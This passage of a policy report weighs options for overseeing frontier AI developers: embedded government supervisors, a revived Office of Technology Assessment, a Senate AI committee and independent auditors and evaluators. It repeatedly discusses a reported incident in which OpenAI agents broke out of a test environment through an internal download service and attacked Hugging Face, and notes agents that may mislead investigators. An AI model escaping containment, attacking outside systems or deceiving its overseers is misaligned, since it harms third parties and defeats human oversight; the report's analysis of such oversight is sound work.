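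The comparison is weakest on measurement. Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, and banks estimate how much they could lose on a bad day, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Bennett believes this gap strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. It probably does, but it also makes a supervisor's mistakes harder to prove. Unlike a bank, a developer may have no accepted figures to cite when it challenges an order based on an official's hunch.

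Supervision also fits the broader proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. A team assigned to a company could then examine its security and internal tools as well as the model it planned to sell next.

### What tests at release can miss

The practical argument for placing officials inside developers is that developers have models that only their own staff use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain how these can differ from the versions on sale. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. They may also let a model change the company's code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Testing the public version, which has safeguards and narrow permissions, reveals little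 about how the same model behaves with weaker safeguards and far wider access.

A model on sale also has a version that stays fixed long enough to be tested. Engineers can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, so a test result from Monday may no longer apply by Friday. Some harm would also come before any release test. A thief could steal an unreleased model, or an internal model that helps to build its successor could pass on its own faults, which might then be much harder for engineers to trace.

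Laws that cover internal use of AI models still leave officials dependent on the company for information. According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both call for quarterly summaries of internal use, but leave the important word "extensively" undefined and give the state no independent way to check what it receives. The EU's AI Act requires a detailed report when a company puts a model on the market, but the main document for a model used internally is a general safety framework. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would let federal officials request code, data and weights, but they could enforce those requests only after the company released the system. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, calls the bill a great first step in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, but regrets that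 companies would not have to disclose anything before training or internal use.

Kwon and Casper point out that officials need to know an AI system exists before they can ask about it, and often only the company can tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit detailed trial plans before testing starts.

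Requiring companies to report more would be cheaper than placing officials inside them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require this, which would help whenever a developer had noticed a problem. The best argument for supervision over reporting is that a company cannot report a problem it has not noticed. A supervisor with access could have asked why OpenAI was not monitoring its evaluation system by default, although she might not have thought to ask.

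### From a training run to release

Suppose a developer plans a training run large enough to fall under Wills's statute, and a team of about 18 officials monitors the company. Before the run starts, the developer tells the team how large the run will be, what abilities it expects the model to have and how it will protect the weights. At this stage, the team would mostly examine how the company manages risk, as bank supervisors do. It would want to know who can halt the run, and whether that person has ever halted one. If the security plan was weak, the team could require a better one before training began, when the change would take days instead of months.

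During training, engineers save intermediate versions of the model and test them. The officials routinely receive the results. If the model's score on a hacking test jumps between two versions, they can ask for the raw data and try to reproduce the test themselves. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is looking for ways around a restriction. Bennett expects supervisors to need the training data only occasionally, for example if they suspect someone has tampered with it.

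The next stage is the one that went wrong at OpenAI. An embedded team would see the plan for the closed test environment, including its connection to the internal download service. An official with safety engineering experience might well question that connection, as Heidy Khlaaf did afterwards. The team could delay the test while engineers closed the connection or arranged for someone to watch the logs. The team might still have missed the problem, since the flaw in the service was unknown. But even an official who trusted the service could have asked what would happen if a model got through it.

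Then the company wants its own engineers to use the model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which concerns independent evaluators with employee-like access, lists three things to check at this stage: how the company monitors AI agents working inside it, what permissions and security controls they have, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the aims their developers intended. Officials could check the same things. They might let a few dozen engineers use the model but bar it from starting training runs, then review the logs after two weeks before allowing more. A legislature could hardly write such limits into a statute, because the right ones would depend on the test results.

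By the time a model is released, the team knows its history. It can tell CAISSI's testers that the company changed a test after a bad result, or that a safeguard worked only after several attempts. The testers still compare models across developers, which a team attached to one company cannot do. After release, the team compares incidents with the risks the company predicted, and uses what it learns to question the plan for the next model.

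Even 18 people could not read more than a small part of what a frontier developer produces. They would rely on employees to select and explain the material, and two managers who wanted to hide something could discuss it in a corridor. Bennett replies that evasion is a problem for every kind of regulation, and that supervisors with broad access are in the best position to catch it. His comparison with other kinds of regulation is right, but supervision could also give false comfort, because the public may assume that officials inside a company have noticed anything dangerous.

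Officials who focus on one company can also miss risks that involve several. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said that bank supervisors had studied individual banks but neglected how trouble could spread between them. Supervisors responded with stress tests and examinations of the same issue at many banks. In AI, several developers might rely on the same flawed test or vulnerable software. Each team of officials would see the problem only at its own company, so a central office would have to compare the teams' findings.

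### Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released its draft text on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three congressional bills, partly because it provides for on-site government evaluators. In November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs quoted the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, describing the bill more modestly as bringing in "an outside set of eyes".

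On-site evaluators would be especially useful for enforcing another part of the draft. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISSI could require a developer to maintain a set level of "meaningful human oversight". It is hard to tell from outside whether a company's engineers carefully review AI-written code or approve it unread, but someone who can watch the work and read the logs has a much better chance.

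The role Hashim and colleagues describe for evaluators is still narrower than the supervision Wills proposes, because it centres on testing models before they go into use. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being evaluated, so a government test required before internal deployment might have come too late, unless the evaluators could also inspect the company's own testing. Wills's supervisors would already have been present, because their role starts with the training run.

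The draft's timetable is a larger problem. Even if the president signed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators might not start work until July 2028 because of the 18-month delay. Meanwhile, the companies are making their own arrangements with the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Company-hired auditors may learn a lot, but they are not public officials and have no power to stop a model.

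### How many people it would take

Bank supervision offers a rough guide to how many officials this would take. In 2014, Bennett reports, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At the same ratio, five frontier developers would require 75 to 100 people, who would cost $22.5 million to $30 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each. The six companies that have made commitments to the White House would require 90 to 120 people, at $27 million to $36 million a year.

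CAISSI could not afford this today. Its whole budget of $10 million would pay for 33 such people, enough for about two companies. But the total cost is less than a third of the $100 million a year that the Great American AI Act would have authorised for it. The government could also charge the developers, since financial regulators commonly fund themselves with fees from the companies they oversee. Split among five developers, the cost would be $4.5 million to $6 million each, less than 0.2 percent of the $3.3 billion a year that a company at the July FRONTIER Act's spending threshold puts into AI.

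These figures leave out computers, secure offices, lawyers and the central staff who would compare the teams' findings. Even if these doubled the cost, the total of $45 million to $60 million a year would be modest for this industry. The banking ratio may also be wrong for AI. A large bank has many more lines of business than a frontier developer, but its supervisors have had decades to standardise the reports they read. A new AI team would have to work out what to ask for while the company kept changing.

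Recruiting these officials looks harder than funding them. The government would need up to 100 people who can follow a frontier training run, and the developers want to hire the same people. Wills thinks public service and real decision-making power will attract some who could earn more elsewhere. He may be right, and a purely advisory agency could not offer that power. Still, a sensible government would probably start with one or two companies and train later teams there.

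The small number of developers also strengthens the case for using public staff rather than private assessors. Khan suggests that with about five laboratories to assess, the government could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry that does not exist yet. ARI likewise wants the government to provide the first independent checks and to hand them over gradually if a healthy private market develops. If many more companies reached the frontier, fully supervising all of them would become impractical, and Bennett would reserve the closest attention for the most important ones.

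### Secrets, model weights and state power

A developer's lead over its rivals may depend on a training method that an engineer could explain in ten minutes. An official who learned it could take it to her next employer without copying any files. Bennett responds that supervisors would rarely need to see training algorithms, which are among a developer's most sensitive secrets. A statute could put them off limits by default and require a written reason for any exception. American law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation. These protections would make leaks less likely, but officials would still remember any secrets they had learned.

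Confidentiality also limits public scrutiny. Bank supervisors promise it in return for candour, so outsiders can rarely judge whether they are too lenient or too harsh. This matters because people who work closely with a company may well become lenient. GovAI recommends that independent evaluators inside companies publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Officials could have the same duty, leaving trade secrets and security weaknesses out of their reports.

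Another worry is that a foreign government could target the supervisors to get at model weights. Wills lists this among the drawbacks of his own proposal. Bennett would have officials examine the weights only at the company's offices and never take a copy away. GovAI argues that assessors working inside a company can have deeper access under stronger security controls. For protecting weights, an embedded team seems safer than a government laboratory that receives copies from every developer. The team's own files would still need protection. Notes on the security weaknesses of all five companies would be extremely valuable to a thief, so the government should probably not keep them in one place.

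The danger of state intrusion is harder to deal with. Wills accepts that wide discretion can conflict with the rule of law and lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. A supervisor might delay a company's model because its chief executive had criticised the president, or gradually extend her scrutiny from dangerous abilities to the political opinions a chatbot expresses. The risk is more than theoretical, since CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Supervisors could use that informal channel to pass on the private plans of every frontier developer. Some people who want insiders at the companies, including the policy writer Anton Leicht, would rather keep the government out of the role, but those insiders would then need someone else's authority to stop anything.

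Legislators could reduce these risks by specifying in law whom the supervisors report to and limiting them to severe harms. They could also let companies quickly appeal any formal order in court, and let supervisors receive users' conversations only after the company had removed identifying details. But these safeguards work best on formal orders, and Wills values supervision partly because it can work through informal advice. A company that expects to see the same supervisor next week may follow a hint that no court would review. If supervisors had to log every informal request and show the log to a congressional committee, they would lose some of that flexibility, but someone outside the executive branch could see how they used it.

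## The case for giving legislatures their own experts

A congressional committee can make little use of a log of supervisors' informal requests if nobody there can tell a sensible request from an improper one. DeFranco and Biersmith (2024) observe in *Assessing the State of AI Policy* that most policymakers lack the knowledge to judge whether an AI technology is safe, so they must depend on experts. A senator with no experts of her own has to defer to an agency defending its record, a company that wants lighter rules, or a campaign group that wants stricter ones. Any of them may be right, but she cannot tell when they are. Supporters of legislative expertise therefore want her to have advisers who answer only to the legislature.

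Members of Congress argued for having their own experts long before frontier AI. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees got their advice on science programmes from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Congress was then mainly worried about the president, whose departments employed the experts. In AI, companies hold most of the knowledge, so a legislator who relies on an agency may be getting a company's account second-hand. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) argues that Congress should not have to rely solely on "the sparknotes from a salesman".

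Legislators who don't understand a technology are also less able to question witnesses about it in public. Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill's Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group* reports that Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, told reporters the 2018 hearings with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg showed how unprepared senators were to ask him relevant questions. Takano has spent years trying to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology until 1995.

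### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created OTA in 1972 to get early warning of the good and bad effects new technologies might have. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes a governing board of six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber, plus the office's director, who could not vote. The chair passed between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, so neither party could issue a subpoena alone if every member voted.

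A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act for the whole committee or for its senior minority member. The board, or the director after consulting it, could also start one. OTA then assigned a small staff team and hired contractors for subjects the team knew less well. A panel of outside experts and interested parties typically criticised the plan and the drafts but did not control the conclusions. After further outside review, OTA sent the report to the committee that had requested it and normally published it. A full assessment often took more than a year.

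*The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*, in Physics Today, explains that each assessment set out several policies Congress could choose from and deliberately recommended none. A similar assessment of AI release rules might compare licensing, compulsory tests and legal liability, estimate how each would work, and leave the choice to the members. This separates technical advice from political decisions fairly well, although the authors still choose which options to include.

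OTA was never large. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995 (about $33.4 million in 2019 prices). Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for the agency's last decade, and temporary workers and contractors brought the total to around 200. OTA produced about 750 documents over its lifetime, roughly 33 a year, counting background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

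### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), one of Congress's own agencies, was a visible way to begin. Its opponents argued mainly that it duplicated work that the National Academies, universities or other congressional offices could do. Some Democrats had raised the same doubt much earlier. In 1979 Jim Sasser, who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge of OTA's budget, said his colleagues' recurring questions made him wonder whether Congress needed it.

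The best evidence against the charge that OTA duplicated other bodies' work is that Congress had to build a replacement after closing it. Congress began directing its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to take up technology assessment only in 2002, and GAO completed 16 assessments by 2019, about one a year. OTA's count of 750 includes many smaller products, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

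Critics had a stronger case when they called OTA slow. Committees often had to vote before a study was finished, though OTA could give them background papers and briefings in the meantime. How much delay matters in AI depends on the question. An 18-month study of what the best models can do would be out of date by the time it was published, but one on how to license developers would probably still be useful, because Congress has spent longer than that arguing about how to regulate them and has not passed a law.

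The charge of bias is harder to settle. OTA's best-known fight began in 1984, when it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was a remote prospect. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA kept it in print after outside reviewers supported it. An honest adviser who reached Carter's conclusion could hardly have avoided offending Reagan's supporters, who saw the episode as a Democratic office attacking a Republican programme. OTA also had Republican defenders, including Amo Houghton, a congressman who had run the glass company Corning.

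Some critics said that OTA served only a narrow group in Congress. The rules for requesting studies partly supported this criticism, since an ordinary member could not directly commission one without a committee chair's support. Equal party representation on the board protected OTA from control by one party, but it gave most members little reason to fight for the office in a budget vote. The free-market R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports that conservatives in particular still have doubts about OTA's effectiveness and its "political baggage".

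### What legislatures have now

GAO set up a larger science team, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, in 2019. It started with 49 analysts and planned to grow to 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. GAO's useful work on AI includes a 2021 framework for federal agencies to use in checking their own AI systems, covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. It also includes an October 2024 report on how companies train and test generative models, and how attackers can get round the safeguards or corrupt the training data. An auditor could also examine whether CAISSI spends its money well and does what the law requires.

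The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from members of Congress in confidence and explains bills. Its roughly 600 staff cover every subject from farm subsidies to nuclear weapons, so it can assign only a few to AI. Its 2023 overview of AI set out the technical and policy issues, but CRS does not run tests or investigate companies.

Britain took a cheaper route. Its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. MPs and members of the House of Lords sit on POST's board with outside scientists. Its best-known product is a four-page briefing, written after interviews with experts and checked by outside reviewers. In late 2023 and early 2024, POST published an explainer on AI and a briefing on the policy choices AI raises. A four-page briefing can't replace a full assessment,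 but a busy MP may read it. A small office is also a less tempting target for budget cuts.

| Body | Size and money | What a legislator gets |
|---|---|---|
| OTA at its end | Up to 143 permanent staff; $21.3 million in 1995 | Long studies with policy options |
| GAO's science team | 49 analysts in 2019, with 140 planned; part of a GAO budget of about $812 million for 2026 | Technology assessments, audits of agencies, short explainers |
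| CRS | About 600 staff on all subjects; about $136 million in 2024 | Confidential answers, explanations of bills |
| POST | A small team of advisers, with doctoral students on placements | Four-page briefings, introductions to researchers |
| Proposed Congressional Office of Technology | No funding in the bill; the latest request was $6 million | Answers within two weeks, reports on emerging technology |

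In 2018 Congress ordered a study of whether these American bodies were enough. The National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises on how government should work, carried it out and recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small office led by a congressional science adviser. The study did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress was already building up GAO, so opponents of a revival cannot fairly cite it as a finding against one.

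The study did find gaps. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that CRS already gave members personal advice, including firm recommendations on request, but that members wanted more. They also wanted a standing list of leading experts to consult or call as witnesses, to replace the contact lists kept by individual offices. In a statement to House appropriators, Takano (2024) said Congress also lacked shorter reports and early warning of new technologies. He said it had given GAO and CRS more money but had never created the advisory office.

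*Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, compares building up the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviving an updated Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and doing both with a division of labour. It favours doing both. That makes sense for AI security because GAO is used to establishing whether an agency followed its instructions, while advising a committee on which instructions to give when the science is unsettled is closer to OTA's old work. But the two offices would have to share a small supply of AI experts.

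### The fight over a Senate AI committee

Even good advice is useful only if a committee acts on it, and the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group noted in its 2024 roadmap that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". Banking, defence and commerce committees can each deal with part of the problem, and each would need its own technical staff.

In September 2026 Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee on AI, a committee set up for that subject alone (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties to create one at the start of the next Congress (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Gallego made the request after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic,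 resigned and warned of an industry-wide rush to build AI that can improve itself.

The idea then became part of a leadership contest. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for Senate majority leader. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to both men asking them to consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described his letter as part of a wider debate among Senate Democrats over how to establish safeguards quickly.

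Van Hollen responded with a different design. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he wants a bipartisan joint committee, stronger oversight by existing committees, and a re-established OTA. He complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January, which suggests that Schumer would work mainly through existing committees.

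Those committees have their own plans. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published an AI framework in October that includes a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A new committee would either take work from committee leaders like her or become one more body that has to agree before a bill can pass. Hickenlooper says it would complement the existing committees, but he does not say whether it could write legislation. Without that power, it could still hold hearings and publish findings, as the Senate's Special Committee on Aging does.

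The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, founded in 1976, is a better precedent. Its permanent staff have clearances to read secret material that most senators' aides never see. A similar AI committee could employ a few people who follow CAISSI and the developers for years and can read classified test results. This seems the strongest reason to create one, because ordinary committees would struggle to justify such specialised staff. But Hickenlooper also hopes the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. If members use it mainly for that purpose, Republicans will have little reason to believe what its experts tell them.

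### Bringing OTA back

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so the office could be revived with money and a new board, without a new statute. Even small sums have been hard to secure. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final law left it out. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked appropriators for the same amount for fiscal 2026 and recalled another attempt that had passed in committee by voice vote but was dropped from the final package.

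Takano's newest bill, introduced in late October 2026, would rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work. Both rules respond to the complaints that helped to end OTA. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is a co-sponsor. Like the three AI bills, this one will lapse in January unless it passes first, and similar bills have failed.

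The funding looks too small for the work promised. Will notes that the bill specifies no funding, and the usual request of $6 million is less than a fifth of OTA's final budget in 2019 prices. At an assumed $200,000 per person, it would pay for 30 people to cover AI, biotechnology, energy and everything else. If five of them worked on AI, they could answer a steady flow of questions but not also write long assessments of the three congressional bills.

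The bill would also let the office use scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. This would quickly bring in people who know current models. But an engineer on leave from a frontier developer would be advising Congress about a company she expects to return to, which undermines the main argument for the office, that its advisers answer to Congress alone. Members' offices face a related problem when they borrow fellows paid by outside funders. The 1972 law barred OTA's director and deputy from other employment, and a revived office could reasonably go further and bar visiting staff from working on questions that affect their own companies.

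### What advisers could have done about the OpenAI escape

Legislative experts would be most useful after an event like the July attack on Hugging Face. A committee's technical adviser could have read OpenAI's claim that its test environment was "highly isolated" and, within a day, drafted questions about the download service, the missing monitoring and who could have stopped the test. She could also have warned the senators that "the environment was secure" and "we found no evidence of other escapes" are different claims. At a hearing, she could pass follow-up questions to a senator, making it much harder for an executive to get away with a vague answer.

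The committee could then demand documents. Democrats will gain subpoena power in January, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists technology investigations that Democrats have promised, including one into the chip maker Nvidia. A subpoena can produce thousands of pages of logs and messages, and a staff without engineers might miss the few that matter. The documents may also take months to arrive, because companies can negotiate over a subpoena or go to court.

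Advisers can also improve the law that follows. They could work out how many past incidents a reporting threshold would have covered, or spot gaps like the unfunded office in the July FRONTIER Act. One competent reader on the committee staff could catch such problems before a bill is published, so Congress should not have to depend on a forum post to find them.

None of this would have stopped the escape. A legislature acts by passing laws, controlling budgets and asking questions. The models broke out of their test environment before any committee knew the test existed. If a company told senators on Monday that it would release a dangerous model on Friday, their advisers could explain the danger, but only the company or an official with legal power could prevent the release. The two-week rule in Takano's bill, though quick for Congress, would be far too slow for that decision.

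These advisers also could not test an unreleased model. The 1972 law forbids OTA to run laboratories or test facilities, and a legislative office would lack the computers and the access anyway. Congress could lift the ban, but it would then compete with CAISSI for the same few testers. The law's requirement that executive agencies give OTA information on request would be more useful. A revived office could ask CAISSI for its methods and raw results and check whether they support CAISSI's public conclusions. Developers might share less with CAISSI if they expected Congress to see it, so the office would need strict rules on trade secrets. If CAISSI lacked money or gave in to political pressure, the legislature's experts would have little good evidence to review.

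The remaining difficulty is that legislators may not want the advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office will last only if members bring it their questions early and keep coming back. Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, and Bill Foster, a physicist, both sponsor the bill but are among the members who need the office least. The office's survival will depend on colleagues who know much less and may prefer an adviser who confirms what they already think.

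## The case for relying on independent evaluators and industry-funded bodies

A government that wants its own AI experts must find them, pay them and give them legal powers, and the United States is doing none of this quickly. When ABC News examined CAISSI in November 2026, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A few private organisations already test frontier models, and developers give them access. The main argument for using them is time, because someone has to examine the models of 2027 even if Congress eventually creates an excellent agency. Leicht would normally let policy adjust step by step to each new model, but he thinks that works only if officials have time to learn from one surprise before the next. He wants the government to direct outside specialists now and debate permanent institutions later.

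### Auditors with a public supervisor

Investors can't inspect a company's books, so an outside accountant reads them in confidence and publishes an opinion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for frontier AI developers. They favour a market of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. Brundage also co-wrote the 2016 paper that backed a federal AI commission.

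Independent auditors would have deep but secure access to confidential information. They would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security were true, and whether its systems and practices met the relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including its management, its computers and the models it uses only internally.

"Audit" can mean anything from reading a company's documents to searching its systems, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as the minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 requires more access and less trust in the company's word. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception, and nobody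 yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Even if an audit today finds no problems, the company may have misled its auditors.

An auditor who depends on a client's fees may also hesitate to displease that client. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

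The proposal includes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The government would still need officials who can tell a good standard from a weak one, but far fewer than it would need to do the audits itself. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that could do this auditing, including METR, so they have an interest in the market growing, but they also know better than most people what current audits miss.

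No federal law requires any of this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, until one does, the government should require audits of the AI it buys, with especially strict requirements for health or defence. This would give companies a commercial reason to accept auditors, although a developer could choose to forgo government contracts instead.

### Evaluators inside the company

Leicht would go further and place third-party evaluators inside each developer permanently. They would read the company's internal messages and logs, sit in its cafeteria and ask to talk to executives. After an incident, they would investigate and tell the government what had happened and what the company needed to change. They could not give the company orders, but if they saw it rushing to automate its own research, they could call an official with the power to intervene.

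Leicht has four reasons for preferring these evaluators to officials. One is skill. He thinks that the NSA can run some tests and CAISSI has talented people, but that the administration may not fully trust CAISSI and the politics of the Commerce Department hold it back. Outside organisations can hire and grow faster. Another reason is that several departments are competing for control of AI policy, and expertise built in one could be wasted if another wins. Something like this has already happened to CAISSI, since the mid-2026 executive order gave it only a consulting role on frontier models. An outside evaluator could work for whichever department won.

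Leicht also values the evaluators' existing relationships with developers. The evaluators know the engineers and can tell when a remark in a chat channel is a joke, but he expects the channel to go quiet if NSA officials join. Finally, he thinks permanent access of this kind is too intrusive for the government to exercise directly. China's ruling party places its own people in companies, and Leicht wants a layer of separation between political leaders and anyone who sees so much of a private business.

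That layer looks thin in the version Leicht thinks could start soonest. The White House would tell developers that it wanted them to admit evaluators, and an official would phone the chief executive when something went wrong. The White House could also ask embedded evaluators to check compliance with its unpublished framework for AI companies. It would then learn much of what an embedded official could have told it, but no statute would limit its questions, and companies that objected would have no court procedure to use. Leicht admits that governing by phone call is objectionable, but he defends it because he doubts Congress will act in time and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to avoid a lawsuit while they prepare to go public.

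The evaluators' good relationships with developers could also make them lenient. Leicht thinks this danger is greatest while companies can choose whether to have evaluators, and that evaluators with a government mandate could be more demanding. Rotating staff and supporting several competing organisations would also help. He still expects blind spots, so he accepts that the government must oversee the evaluators and will need some experts of its own to do so. He calls this oversight an open problem, but considers it easier than overseeing training runs directly. That seems right, and it means outside evaluators can give the government time to build its own expertise but cannot replace that expertise.

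There are also very few independent evaluators. Leicht thinks only METR is close to being able to do the whole job, and that Apollo Research is getting there. Permanent teams at five developers would take dozens of people, and METR would have to recruit them from the same small pool as CAISSI.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation that followed the July attack on Hugging Face shows what access evaluators get without a government mandate. OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its AI agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, instead of the two originally planned, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). After the team raised questions about gaps in its data, OpenAI invited it back twice in August and supplied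 many more records. The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover. It limited the dates to June 26 through July 13, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to its own systems. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes in a post that they also could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. A regulator would want answers to all of these questions. Fortune (2026) reported that commentators questioned the narrow scope and the six-day limit.

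According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack. An investigation limited to the agents' behaviour would have been unlikely to uncover that. Brundage and colleagues argued for auditing the whole company to catch this kind of management failure.

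The investigators could describe the general terms of their access, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others. The company also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained the main model. METR could still tell readers when it thought an important passage was missing, and it said OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions.

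OpenAI also commented on the draft's tone and emphasis, and METR made some changes in response. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it is also a strong argument for a legal right of access, because investigators who could return whether or not the company liked their report would have less reason to soften it.

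METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. METR needed the models because three people could not read so many records in six days. AI agents did much of the reading. They ran on a model that had played a small part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled the investigators. With more time, the investigators could have checked more of the agents' work.

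OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. But the outside investigators had not seen the report before publication or checked its claims. Readers could easily assume they had vouched for more than they had.

Even so, the public learned much more than it would have from OpenAI alone, and METR praised the company for sharing so much at an early stage. Evaluators have sometimes negotiated better terms. For an earlier study of risks inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and confidential evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control over the report.

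### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Curi reports that METR's part in the investigation led critics to single out staff there for their links to effective altruism and to the companies they might oversee. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to join METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to testing models.

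Christiano was not on the board during the investigation, so the most direct version of the charge does not hold. Such ties are common because the field is small, but they can still be harmful. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would address moves like the one from Anthropic to METR, but they would also keep some of the few qualified people from doing work they could do well.

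Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a different, ideological complaint. It accuses evaluators of posing as neutral experts to install themselves as overseers of the industry. The foundation is a partisan campaign group, and part of its case against METR is that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether a test of a model's hacking ability is sound. A more reasonable worry is that someone who already believes AI could cause a catastrophe will interpret ambiguous evidence as alarming. The best protection would be for evaluators with other views to examine the same evidence, which they cannot do if the developer keeps most of it secret.

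Evaluators from outside the AI safety world would bring other problems. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and do not measure things like how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. His criticism may be fair, but a contractor has its own business interests. A government could reasonably use both kinds of evaluator and compare their results.

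### A regulator that the industry pays for

A self-regulatory organisation is a body funded by an industry that sets and enforces rules for its members under a public regulator. In the US securities industry, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for firms that buy and sell investments for customers, examines those firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, so a firm cannot avoid its oversight by resigning. The industry pays for most of the daily oversight, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

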